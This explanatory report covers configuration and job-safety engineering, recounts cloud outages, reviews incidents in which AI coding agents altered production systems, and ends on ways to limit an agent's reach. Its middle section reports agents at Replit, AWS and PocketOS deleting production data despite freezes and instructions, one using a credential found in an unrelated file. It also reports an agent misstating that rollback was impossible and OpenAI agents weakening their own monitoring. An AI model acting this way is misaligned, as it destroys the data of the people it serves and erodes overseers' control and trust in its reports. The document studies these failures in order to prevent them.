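Killing and restarting a job that seems stuck can make matters worse. Google's chapter *Data Processing Pipelines* warns that engineers often do this, and that a job without checkpoints then starts over. For a data analysis this wastes time, but for an invoice job without keys to prevent duplicate charges, it means new charges for everyone who has already paid.

A proper stop command tells the invoice job to take no new customers, finish the charges in progress, and save the result for each order. It also prevents the scheduler from restarting the job and holds any waiting receipts and packing orders. The job might then report 12,000 customers charged, 27,990 not started and 10 unknown. The shop can ask the payment company about those ten, using their keys, and later resume with the rest. If the charges were wrong, the saved list shows which customers need refunds.

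### What can't be left to the agent

Even if the shop puts all these rules in the agent's instructions, a job can still run twice. A colleague, a second agent or the scheduler may start the same job, or the software that carries the agent's requests may retry them without notifying the model. When Li added such hidden retries, the share of episodes in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. A better model helps little when a check can't reveal what happened. In those cases, the services' own rules accounted for 81% of the differences in duplicates that Li could explain, and the choice of model for 8%.

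So the job, or the service it calls, has to recognise repeated keys, enforce the lock, reject empty selections, apply the caps and save its progress. The agent shouldn't be able to switch these checks off with an input such as `force`. The agent is responsible for choosing the right job, judging whether the preview count makes sense, and keeping the same key when it retries.

Software between the agent and the service can handle some of this, such as attaching the keys automatically, but it can't make the service accept them. In Li's tests, the network sometimes delivered a request twice without any error, and if the service accepted no keys, nothing on the agent's side could prevent the duplicate. Before the shop lets an agent start the invoice job, it should confirm that its payment company accepts keys and how long it stores them.

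## Why can one configuration change break a service everywhere at once?

A job acts on the orders or baskets it selects, but a configuration change affects every server that reads the setting. Suppose the kitchen shop now has a million active customers and 1,000 web servers in several regions. An operations agent tries to lower the cache's age limit from 600 seconds to 60. But it writes "60s" instead of 60, and the web server's code crashes if the value isn't a number. The mistake spreads like this:

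1. The agent writes the value to the configuration store, which accepts it and reports success.
2. The store copies the value to a relay in each region.
3. Every web server keeps a connection open to its nearest relay and receives the value within seconds.
4. Each server loads the value straight away, without waiting for a restart, and crashes.

Spare servers don't help, because they receive the same value. The shop uses several regions so that a power cut in one leaves the others running, but they all share one configuration store. A server that restarts reads "60s" again and crashes again.

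Cloudflare (2026) describes such a system. The company's network sits between websites and their visitors, where it speeds up pages and blocks attacks. Its Quicksilver component delivers a new setting to 90% of its servers within seconds. Cloudflare releases code much more slowly, in stages. A new version first handles employees' traffic, then that of free customers, then a growing share of everyone else's, and software reverts it if it detects a problem. Settings skipped these stages until Cloudflare changed its procedures after two outages in late 2025.

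Fast rollout is useful because a rule that blocks an attack should take effect at once, and customers expect a changed setting to work right away. But it also means that an unusual value can trigger a dormant bug on every server at the same moment.

### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

A program called Service Control checks that each Google Cloud request is authorised and within the customer's usage quota. Google's incident report, which its customer Ventrata reproduces in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), traces the outage to a feature that Google added to Service Control on 29 May. Google released the code region by region, but the faulty part ran only if a certain kind of policy was present. No region had such a policy yet, so the fault did not appear during the rollout.

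At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy with blank fields entered the databases that Service Control reads. The databases copied it worldwide within seconds. The new code had no instructions for handling a blank field, so Service Control crashed in every region, restarted, read the same policy and crashed again.

Google's engineers were investigating within two minutes and knew the cause within ten. An off switch they had already built for this part of the code was ready to roll out after about 25 minutes and in place everywhere within 40. Smaller regions recovered first. In the large Iowa region, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the policy database, and recovery took up to 2 hours 40 minutes. Some products took longer. Google's status page ran on the same cloud, so customers waited about an hour for the first public notice.

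Google promised to let requests through if one of Service Control's checks fails, and to spread global data gradually so there is time to detect faults. It also promised to put changes to critical programs behind switches that are off by default. Google says such a switch would have exposed the bug before the feature reached customers.

### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare sells a product that detects bots (automated visitors to websites). The product scores each request with a machine-learning model, and a file lists the features of the request that the model uses. Every five minutes, software built a new version of this file from a database and sent it to Cloudflare's whole network.

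Cloudflare (2025) recounts that its engineers changed the database's permissions at 11:05 UTC. The query that built the file now also covered a second set of tables, so it returned duplicate entries. The file normally listed about 60 features, but the duplicates pushed it past the 200 that the software reading it could hold. The code didn't handle the error, so the program that carries customers' traffic crashed and visitors saw error pages.

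Cloudflare rolled out the permissions change gradually, but this didn't contain the damage, because any database machine that had received the change could produce a bad file for the entire network. The gradual rollout also confused the engineers, because the network recovered whenever an unchanged machine happened to build the file, then failed again when a changed one did. They suspected an attack, especially because Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, coincidentally went down at the same time.

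Customers saw the first errors at 11:28. Engineers stopped the system from generating new files at 14:24 and had sent out an older, correct one by 14:30. Full recovery took until 17:06 because some services needed restarts and a backlog of logins overloaded the customer dashboard. Cloudflare promised to check files it generates itself as strictly as input from customers, to add more off switches, and to review how each part of its traffic software handles errors.

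By the companies' accounts, no AI agent started either outage. TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025) reproduces Google's first explanation, an "invalid automated quota update", which is ordinary automation. Cloudflare's bot detector uses machine learning, but the model had no part in changing the permissions or building the file.

### Configuration's share of incidents

*How to Fight Production Incidents?* (2022), by Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues, studies serious incidents in a large cloud service, which Satarin (2023) identifies as Microsoft Teams in a talk on the paper. According to Satarin, configuration bugs caused 12.5% of the 152 incidents and code bugs caused 27%. Operators resolved 47% of the configuration incidents by rolling back, which suggests that many came from recent changes. The sample leaves out about 35% of incidents because they had no complete written review.

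Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* gives a much higher figure. Configuration changes triggered 31% of the company's outages between 2010 and 2017, and new versions of programs triggered 37%. But Google counted triggers, whereas the Teams study counted root causes. The June 2025 outage would be a configuration incident by its trigger and probably a code bug by its root cause. Different definitions may also partly explain why *What bugs cause production cloud incidents?* (2019) attributes only a few of Azure's 2018 outages to configuration errors.

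*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses the Teams figures to set the mix of faults in its test of operations agents. Newer incident reports don't give a percentage, but they show that the problem persists. On 27 February 2026, a configuration change to the safety filter that all Gemini models share caused errors for 1 hour 58 minutes, until engineers rolled it back (Google Cloud, 2026). The fault also disrupted an AI support agent that depends on Gemini. An operations agent that uses the same models might fail just when its owner needs it.

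### Rejecting a bad value

A schema formally describes what a valid setting looks like. The shop's schema might require the age limit to be a whole number between 30 and 3,600. The configuration store would then reject "60s" and return an error, and the agent could correct its mistake before any server received it. The store would also reject zero, which would make the servers ignore the cache.

Google could have rejected any quota policy with a blank field, and Cloudflare could have rejected any file with more than 200 features. Servers should repeat these checks when they load a configuration, in case it reached them unchecked.

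A schema can't catch a bad value that is still valid. If the agent sets the age limit to 3,000 seconds, the value passes, and customers may see old prices for 50 minutes. A schema also can't catch a bug that appears only after several valid changes. To find such faults, the shop has to try the value on real traffic, but it can start with a small share of that traffic.

### A staged rollout in numbers

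In a staged rollout, the shop gives the new value to 1% of its customers, then 10%, 50% and 100%, with a wait before each increase. Suppose a faulty value does no visible harm for the first five minutes, perhaps because it slowly fills the servers' memory. The number of customers on the new value when the fault appears depends on the wait:

| Wait at each stage | Share reached after five minutes | Customers exposed | Time to reach everyone without a fault |
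| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No stages | 100% | 1,000,000 | Seconds |
| 1 minute | 100% | 1,000,000 | 3 minutes |
| 2 minutes | 50% | 500,000 | 6 minutes |
| 3 minutes | 10% | 100,000 | 9 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 1% | 10,000 | 30 minutes |

The shop's software also needs time to detect the errors and stop the rollout. If that takes two more minutes, a rollout with three-minute waits will have reached 50%, and 500,000 customers will have the faulty value. With ten-minute waits, the number stays at 10,000. So each wait has to be longer than the fault's delay and the detection time combined.

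These figures apply when each customer always reaches the same group of servers. If the shop updates 1% of its servers and sends each request to a server chosen at random from all of them, a customer who makes 50 requests has a 40% chance of reaching an updated server at least once (1 − 0.99^50). Cloudflare avoids this in the system that runs customers' own programs by giving groups of customers separate copies of the service. It updates the copies for free customers first.

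The first group to get the change must also use the part of the software that the setting affects. If the setting affects gift cards and nobody in the first 1% buys one, ten minutes without errors don't show that the change is safe. In the same way, Google's code reached every region without running.

A shop can also roll out a change one region at a time, which makes it easier to send customers elsewhere if one region fails. Until the rollout finishes, though, the regions have different settings, and the software has to work with both. For example, a customer might buy a gift card in a region that has started selling them and find that another region doesn't accept it. Hochstein (2025), in *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up*, asks whether Google's plan to spread quota data gradually will cause a future outage through this kind of inconsistency.

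### Stopping without waiting for a person

Cloudflare now requires each team to define in advance which measurements show that a change has failed, and how to respond. Its rollout software checks these measurements at every stage and reverts the change if they are bad. Since early 2026, a tool called Snapstone has applied the same method to settings. In the shop, the software could compare errors, loading times and completed orders between customers with the old value and those with the new one. It needs the order count because a setting that hides the "buy" button might cause no errors.

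The shop shouldn't rely on the agent to stop and revert a bad rollout. In Tian and colleagues' test, faults lasted four to twelve minutes, and agents often found the cause but almost never finished a repair in time. The test was deliberately harsh, with about six faults active at once, but rollout software has a much simpler task because it only has to stop and revert.

A gradual change can still do a lot of damage if nothing stops it automatically. On 20 February 2026, a new clean-up job at Cloudflare requested the customer address blocks that were due for deletion, but it left the filter's value empty. The server therefore returned every customer block, and the job began removing them one by one. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, report that it withdrew about 1,100 blocks, a quarter of the total, in the 50 minutes before an engineer stopped it. Full recovery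 came more than six hours after the outage began. Cloudflare plans to introduce a stricter schema for such requests and software that halts unusually fast or broad deletions.

Health checks can also come too early. Azure Front Door, Microsoft's service for delivering websites, failed worldwide on 29 October 2025 despite a staged rollout with checks at each stage. *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025) explains that the servers loaded a faulty configuration without trouble and reported that they were healthy, then crashed later while cleaning up old data in the background. By then the rollout had reached every region. Microsoft has since made servers finish this cleanup before they report success, so that such a fault shows up within ten seconds.

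### Keeping the last good value

Each server can also save the last configuration that worked and keep using it if it can't read a new one. With this rule, the shop's servers would have ignored "60s" and kept using 600. Cloudflare calls this "fail stale" and has adopted it where possible.

In the Azure outage, the faulty configuration had passed every check, so the system saved it as the new "last known good" version. A server should therefore keep several earlier versions, and accept a new one as good only after running it for a while. Microsoft now lets its operators return to any earlier version with one click. It has also designed a separate process for each server, called Food Taster, which loads every new configuration before the programs that serve customers do, so that a faulty one can crash this process without customers noticing.

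Saved copies also help when a server can't get a configuration at all. On 30 September 2026, according to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026), some network gateways restarted and couldn't fetch their settings from an overloaded service. After about 30 minutes of failed attempts, they loaded their saved copies and reconnected. However, an old copy may lack a rule that blocks an attacker.

### Failing open or closed

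A server with no usable configuration can fail open, continuing without the feature, or fail closed, refusing the request. The right choice depends on the feature. If the shop's product recommendations fail, the page should appear without them, but if the login check fails, the shop should refuse all logins, because otherwise anyone could open anyone's account.

Google chose to make its quota checks fail open, so requests go through when the checks break. Some customers may exceed their limits for a while, but that is far better than rejecting everyone's requests.

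Failing open can still block people. In November, some of Cloudflare's customers were on an older version of its traffic software, which didn't crash but gave every visitor a bot score of zero. Websites with rules against bots then blocked large numbers of real people.

### An author and a difference for every change

Programmers keep code in version control, software that records every change along with its author, date and reason. A shop can store its settings the same way and let only the rollout software copy them to the configuration store. A reviewer can then see, before the agent's change goes out, that it replaces `600` with `"60s"`. If the agent has its own account, the record also shows that the agent made the change and for which task.

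When something breaks, engineers can look up what changed in the last few minutes, but only if the record of changes is complete. If an agent writes directly to the configuration store, the configuration files no longer match the live system, and the next rollout may overwrite the agent's change without anyone noticing.

Files that software generates are often not kept in version control, as paddo points out. Nobody edited Cloudflare's feature file, so there was no author to ask. If Cloudflare had saved each version, comparing them would have shown the list growing from about 60 entries to more than 200. Engineers would still have had to connect that growth to a permissions change in another system. Cloudflare has since made a company-wide log of changes mandatory.

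### Urgent fixes

Staging delays good changes as much as bad ones. If the agent has a setting that would stop an attack on the shop, a rollout with ten-minute waits leaves half the customers unprotected for 30 minutes. Customers of Microsoft services like Azure Front Door expect a new setting to take effect worldwide within five to ten minutes, but after the October outage Microsoft slowed rollouts to about 45 minutes. It planned to speed them up again once Food Taster was running.

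Cloudflare's next outage, on 5 December 2025, happened during an emergency of this kind. Cloudflare (2025) reports that engineers were protecting customers from a serious flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. They gradually rolled out a change that made the company's firewall inspect more of each request. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger amount of data, so they turned it off through the system that updates every server within seconds. Turning it off triggered a bug that had been in the code for years, and sites that account for 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic returned errors for about 25 minutes.

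Cloudflare rolled out the urgent change in stages. It skipped them for a change to a testing tool, which wasn't urgent because the tool had no effect on customers' traffic. The shop should still keep its fast route, because the same system restored Cloudflare's service within about a minute once engineers reverted the change. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) still defends off switches, because they give operators more ways to respond when a system behaves unexpectedly.

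A better compromise is to shorten the stages in an emergency. The shop could check the value against its schema, apply it to 1% of customers for five minutes, and then send it to everyone. Cloudflare's alarms went off three minutes after the December change, so a five-minute first stage would probably have caught it. A stage that short would miss slower faults, but the shop may accept that risk during an attack. Returning to a value that worked everywhere an hour ago is usually less risky than trying a new one, so a rollback can move faster, though it can also fail. When Microsoft rolled back a change on 1 October 2026, it checked the result in one region first and still finished the rollback in all affected regions within an hour.

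Nobody should be able to skip the checks just because they block a change, even an urgent one. Three weeks before Azure Front Door's global outage, its protection system correctly blocked a faulty configuration. Engineers then bypassed the system during a manual clean-up, and the configuration spread and crashed servers, mostly in Europe and Africa. An operations agent whose change is blocked might try the same bypass, so its credential shouldn't allow it.

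## What has happened when AI agents changed live systems?

People and ordinary automation caused the outages described so far, but AI agents have damaged live systems too. Four cases between July 2025 and April 2026 drew enough attention that outsiders could reconstruct at least part of what happened. All four involved tools sold mainly for writing software, but a coding agent with credentials for production systems can do as much harm as an agent dedicated to managing servers.

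The evidence is uneven. In two of the cases, the people who lost data posted about it in detail within days. The other two happened at Amazon. Most of what is known about them comes from anonymous employees and leaked documents, and Amazon disputes their account.

### Replit's agent during a code freeze

Replit runs a platform where people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was testing it. Fortune reports that the agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

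The project was under a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change production, and the agent had been explicitly told not to proceed without a person's approval. Software enforced neither rule, and the agent still had a working connection to the production database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data and called the deletion unacceptable, so the two sides agree on the main facts.

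The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data by hand. He suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or didn't know what options he had. If he had believed it, he might have given up on data he could still recover. Lemkin later said he should have challenged the agent's claim that it had deleted the database, because that was also wrong. Masad's post shows that data did disappear from production, so Lemkin presumably meant that the loss wasn't permanent.

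When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had panicked after some queries returned nothing. This is poor evidence of the cause, because the model generated the explanation afterwards, in reply to an upset user, and the agent was also wrong about the rollback. Empty results may still have contributed, as they did when Google's automation erased its own machines.

Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development and production databases and improve its rollback system. The company was also building a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. Neither the separation nor the planning mode relies on the agent to follow instructions.

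### Amazon's Kiro and a cost tool in China

In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, the service AWS customers use to see what they are spending, failed in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported in February 2026 that the interruption had lasted 13 hours and had followed changes by Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, and the agent chose to delete the environment and rebuild it.

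Deleting a test system and rebuilding it can be a sensible repair. Engineers often describe a system in a template, which software can use to rebuild everything in a known state. Last Week in AWS, a newsletter critical of Amazon's handling of the story, describes Kiro's action as a teardown and replacement through CloudFormation, AWS's tool for building systems from templates. In production, customers have no service until the rebuild finishes, and anything missing from the template may be missing afterwards.

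Amazon says it was a coincidence that its engineers were using an AI tool. In its public reply, it attributes the event to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The company told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro asks for authorisation before each action unless the user changes that setting.

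The newspaper's sources gave a different account of the permissions. They said AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave the tools the same access as that person. They also said the engineers involved didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require. One senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable", because engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervening.

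These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. The misconfigured role allowed Kiro to delete the environment and, if the sources are right, Kiro chose to delete it. With a narrower role, the attempt would have failed with an error message. Amazon points out that a person with the same role could also have deleted the environment, but that doesn't show that a person would have. To judge that, outsiders would need to know exactly what the engineers asked Kiro to do and whether anyone approved the deletion. Amazon wrote an internal review of the event, but its public statement doesn't include either detail or explain how engineers restored the service.

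AWS has since required peer review for access to production. This doesn't show what caused the incident, because a second reviewer can catch a person's mistake as well as an agent's. The Decoder, however, finds the new rule hard to reconcile with user error as the whole explanation.

The two sides also disagree about the scale. Amazon calls the interruption brief and "extremely limited", and says no customer contacted it about the failure. The interruption affected one service, and AWS's computing, storage and database services kept running. The Financial Times also reported a second incident, involving another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that this had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later acknowledged to GeekWire that there had been a second event, but said it had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

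### Amazon's online shop in March 2026

Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in one week in early March 2026. During the longest, on 5 March, shoppers couldn't check out, see their account details or get product prices for six hours. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that a document for an internal meeting listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. Somebody deleted the reference before the meeting, but the Financial Times saw both versions.

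According to Tom's Hardware's *In wake of outage, Amazon calls upon senior engineers to address issues*, the briefing note also described the incidents as having a "high blast radius" and warned that best practices for using generative AI were not yet fully established.

Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools, and that none involved code written by AI. In the incident that did involve AI tools, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI", because its systems had let one team's error spread further than it should have.

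Part of this disagreement comes from counting different things. The deleted passage concerned a trend over several months, while Amazon's reply covers a few outages in one week, so both could be right. Amazon's statement that no AI wrote the code also doesn't rule out other AI-assisted changes, including the one Amazon describes, in which an engineer acted on an AI tool's advice.

Internal figures that Business Insider obtained suggest this was the 2 March incident, in which customers saw wrong delivery times when they put items in their carts. *Amazon may have lost 120,000 orders because of its AI coding tool*, a summary of that reporting, gives figures of nearly 120,000 lost orders and 1.6 million website errors. An internal review named Amazon's AI tool Q as one of the primary contributors. If Amazon meant this incident, then by its account AI played no part in the far larger outage on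 5 March. Amazon reportedly lost 6.3 million orders in that outage, according to The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*.

Amazon's response was also disputed. The press reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior colleague to approve AI-assisted changes, but Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI. NDTV described internal documents that set out a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems, under which engineers must document each change and get two reviews. Amazon's denial could be consistent with these documents if the new rules apply to every change, whether or not AI helped with it. Business Insider's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'* also lists problems that would worry an operator that doesn't use AI, such as corrupted data and engineers bypassing required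 authorisation.

According to Amazon, an engineer, not an agent, made the change to production, using their own access and acting on wrong advice from an AI tool. Restricting the tool's credential would therefore have made no difference.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday, 24 April 2026, its founder had an agent working in staging, the company's test copy. The agent was the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives the founder's version of the next few steps:

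1. The agent found that a credential in staging didn't match, and set out to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database's files.
2. It needed a token, a kind of credential, to do so. It found one in a file that had nothing to do with its task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web addresses for the company's services.
3. It sent a single delete command, with the volume's identifier, to Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS.
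4. Railway's software accepted the token, which was valid for the whole account, and deleted the volume at once. The volume turned out to contain the production database.
5. The volume's backups disappeared with it.

The deletion took nine seconds. Crane restored the service from the newest usable backup, which was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

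Railway confirms the central facts but explains them differently. Abdelwahab writes in the company's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the agent missed a safeguard by accident. A person who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent used an older interface meant for programs, where deletion was immediate.

Crane complained that every Railway token gave full control. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, including some limited to a single project and environment, but conceded that Railway hadn't made it obvious which to choose. A narrower token might not have saved the database, because Crane wanted a token for the web addresses of his services, and it would probably have needed access to production. The project tokens Abdelwahab describes limit where a program can act, but he mentions no way to restrict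 one to a single kind of command.

Crane also blamed Cursor, which advertises protection against destructive commands. His project had its own written rules, and one that the agent quoted back to him prohibited destructive "git commands" (commands for the version control program Git) unless a user asked for them. Deleting a Railway volume is not a Git command, so the rule didn't strictly cover it. In its apology, the agent nevertheless treated the rule as broken, and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That explanation fits the facts, but it is no better as evidence than the Replit agent's claim that it panicked.

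More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the database. Then Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, contacted him, and the data was back within 30 minutes. Both men confirmed this, according to Leib (2026) in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. PocketOS therefore spent most of the weekend waiting for an answer.

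The data came from "disaster backups", which Railway keeps at another site in case it loses a data centre. Deleting the volume had made its backups look unavailable on Railway's website. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data again, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as "apparently in full". Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the older route.

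### The four cases compared

| Case | Permission | Missing check | Recovery route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replit, July 2025 | Access to the production database from development | No software enforced the freeze | Lemkin recovered the data by hand |
| Kiro, December 2025 | A role with broader access than AWS expected | Approval by a second person | Service returned after a reported 13 hours, and Amazon's statement doesn't explain how |
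| Amazon's shop, March 2026 | An engineer's own access, with an AI tool as adviser | A limit on how far one team's error could spread | Amazon addressed the fault and updated its internal guidance |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | A token for the whole Railway account | A delay or confirmation before deletion | A three-month-old backup, then Railway's offsite copies |

At Replit, AWS and PocketOS, an agent deleted something in production and no software stopped it. Two of the agents had instructions that should have discouraged the deletion, but they went ahead anyway. Narrower credentials could have prevented at least the deletion by Kiro at AWS, and PocketOS recovered using backups that the agent couldn't reach.

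The Replit agent already had a connection to production, but the PocketOS agent had to look for a token and could not have continued without the one it found in a file. A company that reviews only the permissions it has deliberately given an agent would miss tokens the agent can find on its own.

In both the Kiro and PocketOS cases, the agent reportedly deleted something to fix a problem. As far as the accounts show, neither agent's task called for a deletion. Abdelwahab argues that a person knows what "production" means even when the software treats it like any other environment, while an agent may not connect the volume's identifier with a business that depends on it. This plausibly explains the PocketOS case, but the explanation comes from a company whose own software also failed to distinguish production from other environments.

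### Other reports

Another case resembles a job that acts on the wrong targets. The engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to update a new website when the automation began to delete the live one, including a database with years of course data. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, traces this to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, which meant the software could not distinguish the real system from duplicates that were safe to remove. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS support. He blamed himself for letting the agent both write and carry out the changes, because this removed the checks that should have prevented the deletion.

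Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, mentions an agent that responded to a warning about a database's structure by deleting 87 tables, and another that deleted a database on AWS and its snapshots. He blames the tools rather than the agents. Madden writes for Prisma, which makes database tools, so he is also arguing for better products of the kind his employer makes.

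OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring they were under.

AI played a less direct part in some of the outages of November 2026. AI tools were finding security flaws quickly, and IT teams were hurrying to fix them. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that some of the patches caused systems to fail. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) also links the outages to faster bug discovery. Outages caused this way are related to AI in some sense, but they are not evidence of how risky it is to let an agent run a server.

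Agents may soon have more opportunities to cause incidents directly. The engineer Boris Tane wants them to respond to alarms first and call a person only when they can't solve the problem, and he has started a company to build this. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, compares the idea to automating a control system with some of the most complex software ever built, and he expects strange failures. This is an experienced engineer's forecast, and there isn't much data yet to test it.

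### Why these cases give no failure rate

News stories alone can't show how often agents break things, because the rate also depends on how many changes agents make. Suppose journalists found 20 serious deletions in a year. That would be one in every 1,000 changes if agents had made 20,000 changes to production that year, but one in a million if they had made 20 million.

Surveys don't measure how often AI agents' actions cause failures in live systems. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) covers a report suggesting that four in five organisations have had an outage because of AI code. This figure counts organisations with at least one outage, so a company with one failure in a million changes counts as much as a company with one a day. It also concerns code that AI wrote, not commands that an agent ran. paddo cites a survey of 200 engineering leaders in which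 78% reported more production incidents traceable to AI-generated code, although 94% rated such code better than human work at the time of review. paddo notes that the survey doesn't connect particular changes with the failures that followed.

Deletions are also more likely to be reported publicly. A deletion happens at a known moment, its cause is often obvious, and it gives somebody a good reason to complain. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days. A bad setting may do no visible harm for days, as with GitHub's shortened refresh time, and engineers may then blame the traffic. If an agent was working with an engineer's permissions, as Kiro reportedly was, the records may show only the engineer's name. So having few well-documented cases involving caches, jobs or settings is weak evidence that agents handle them safely.

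Companies have reasons to keep quiet about accidents, too. Amazon published its two statements only after newspapers had obtained internal information. Small firms and individuals like Crane and Lemkin can post freely, which may make accidents at small firms look more common than they are.

The reports also contain errors, some of which persist. Techzine wrote that PocketOS could not fully recover its recent data, which both Crane and Railway later contradicted. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an entry in the OECD's public database of AI incidents, attributes "significant data loss" to the event in an AI-generated summary. Anyone who used such entries to count incidents by severity would record a permanent loss that didn't happen. Counting news stories can also make one event look like many. The AI Incident Database groups several articles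 about the Kiro outage under one entry, but a news search would count each article separately.

Success stories have the opposite bias. Amazon's Kiro team describes an agent that diagnosed a fault in under 14 minutes and left the decision to the engineer on call. Somarouthu (2026), in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, reports that 96.9% of this agent's tool calls only read information. That leaves about 31 calls in every 1,000 that might change something. Calculating a failure rate would also require a count of how many of those calls went wrong, and the figure comes from a single team, which also makes the product.

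The cases also cannot show whether agents are worse than people. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence of more frequent mistakes with AI tools. Amazon is in a good position to know because it has records of changes made with and without these tools, but others can't check its claim unless it publishes the number of changes and failures for each. A fair comparison would also have to match the tasks, because engineers may give agents the easy work and keep the risky changes.

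## How can the reach of an agent's action be limited?

At PocketOS, an agent deleted the production database with one command because the token it had found was valid for the whole hosting account. A system can place several limits between an agent's decision and its effect, so that if one fails, the others still apply. They apply in roughly this order: the agent's identity, its credential, the list of available actions, a dry run, a check at the moment of execution, limits on speed, and an emergency stop.

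### A separate identity

An agent that runs with an engineer's permissions, as Kiro reportedly did at AWS, can do whatever the engineer can do. Papapanagiotou and colleagues rule this out at Google because a single bad prompt, combined with a developer's permanent access, could take down systems worldwide. Google's agents have identities that software can tell apart from people's, so systems can reserve certain actions for people, and investigators can trace each change to the agent that made it.

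Governments give similar advice. On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency, announced joint guidance on AI agents with the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and four other agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD, 2026) recommends that each agent have its own cryptographic keys and that a registry list every approved agent. Systems should refuse any agent or key that isn't in the registry. If the kitchen shop's agent misbehaves, staff can then remove its entry without locking out an engineer.

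### Credentials that expire

Least privilege is the rule that an agent or person holds only the permissions its present task needs. An operations agent makes this difficult, because over a month it may need to clear caches, start jobs and change settings. A permanent account with all those permissions would be far too broad for any single task. The shop can instead give the agent read access and add permissions one task at a time:

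1. The agent requests permission to clear the kettle's cache entry, and names the support ticket about the wrong price.
2. A credential service checks the agent's identity and confirms that the ticket is open.
3. The service issues a token that allows one operation, deleting, on one entry for ten minutes.
4. The cache verifies the token and deletes the entry.

If the model writes "all" instead of "kettle", the cache rejects the request. If somebody leaves the token in a file, it is useless ten minutes later, whereas the PocketOS token still worked when the agent found it.

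ASD and its partners recommend credentials of this kind for high-impact actions. They also warn about software that checks permissions only once, when the agent starts, because it may keep using an old "allow" decision long after the reason for it has gone. In August 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) added that organisations should count keys and logged-in sessions as part of an agent's blast radius, according to *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026).

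The joint guidance includes an invented example of overly broad permissions. An agent that installs security patches can write almost anywhere on a company's computers. An insider asks it to install a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. If it could write only to the folders that patches affect, the deletion would fail.

ASD (2026) relays an ABC News report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the removal. A booking system that let customers change only their own entries would have blocked this, whatever the assistant had inferred about its user's wishes.

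Narrow credentials can delay a repair, though. An agent that only has permission to clear one cache entry must request a new token before it can restart the web server. If the credential service fails in the same outage, the agent can't get one. The shop's engineers therefore need an emergency account that works without the service and that the agent can't access.

### A fixed list of actions

Some agents can enter any command in a shell, the text interface through which administrators control a computer. It is hard to write software that predicts what such a command will do. A filter can block commands that contain the word "delete", but the agent may run a script that deletes files without that word appearing in the command.

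A typed action has a fixed name and a fixed set of inputs, such as `clear_entry` with a product number. Because the operation and target are explicit, the software that receives the action can look up which services depend on that target and calculate what might break. It can also refuse any action that isn't on the list of permitted ones.

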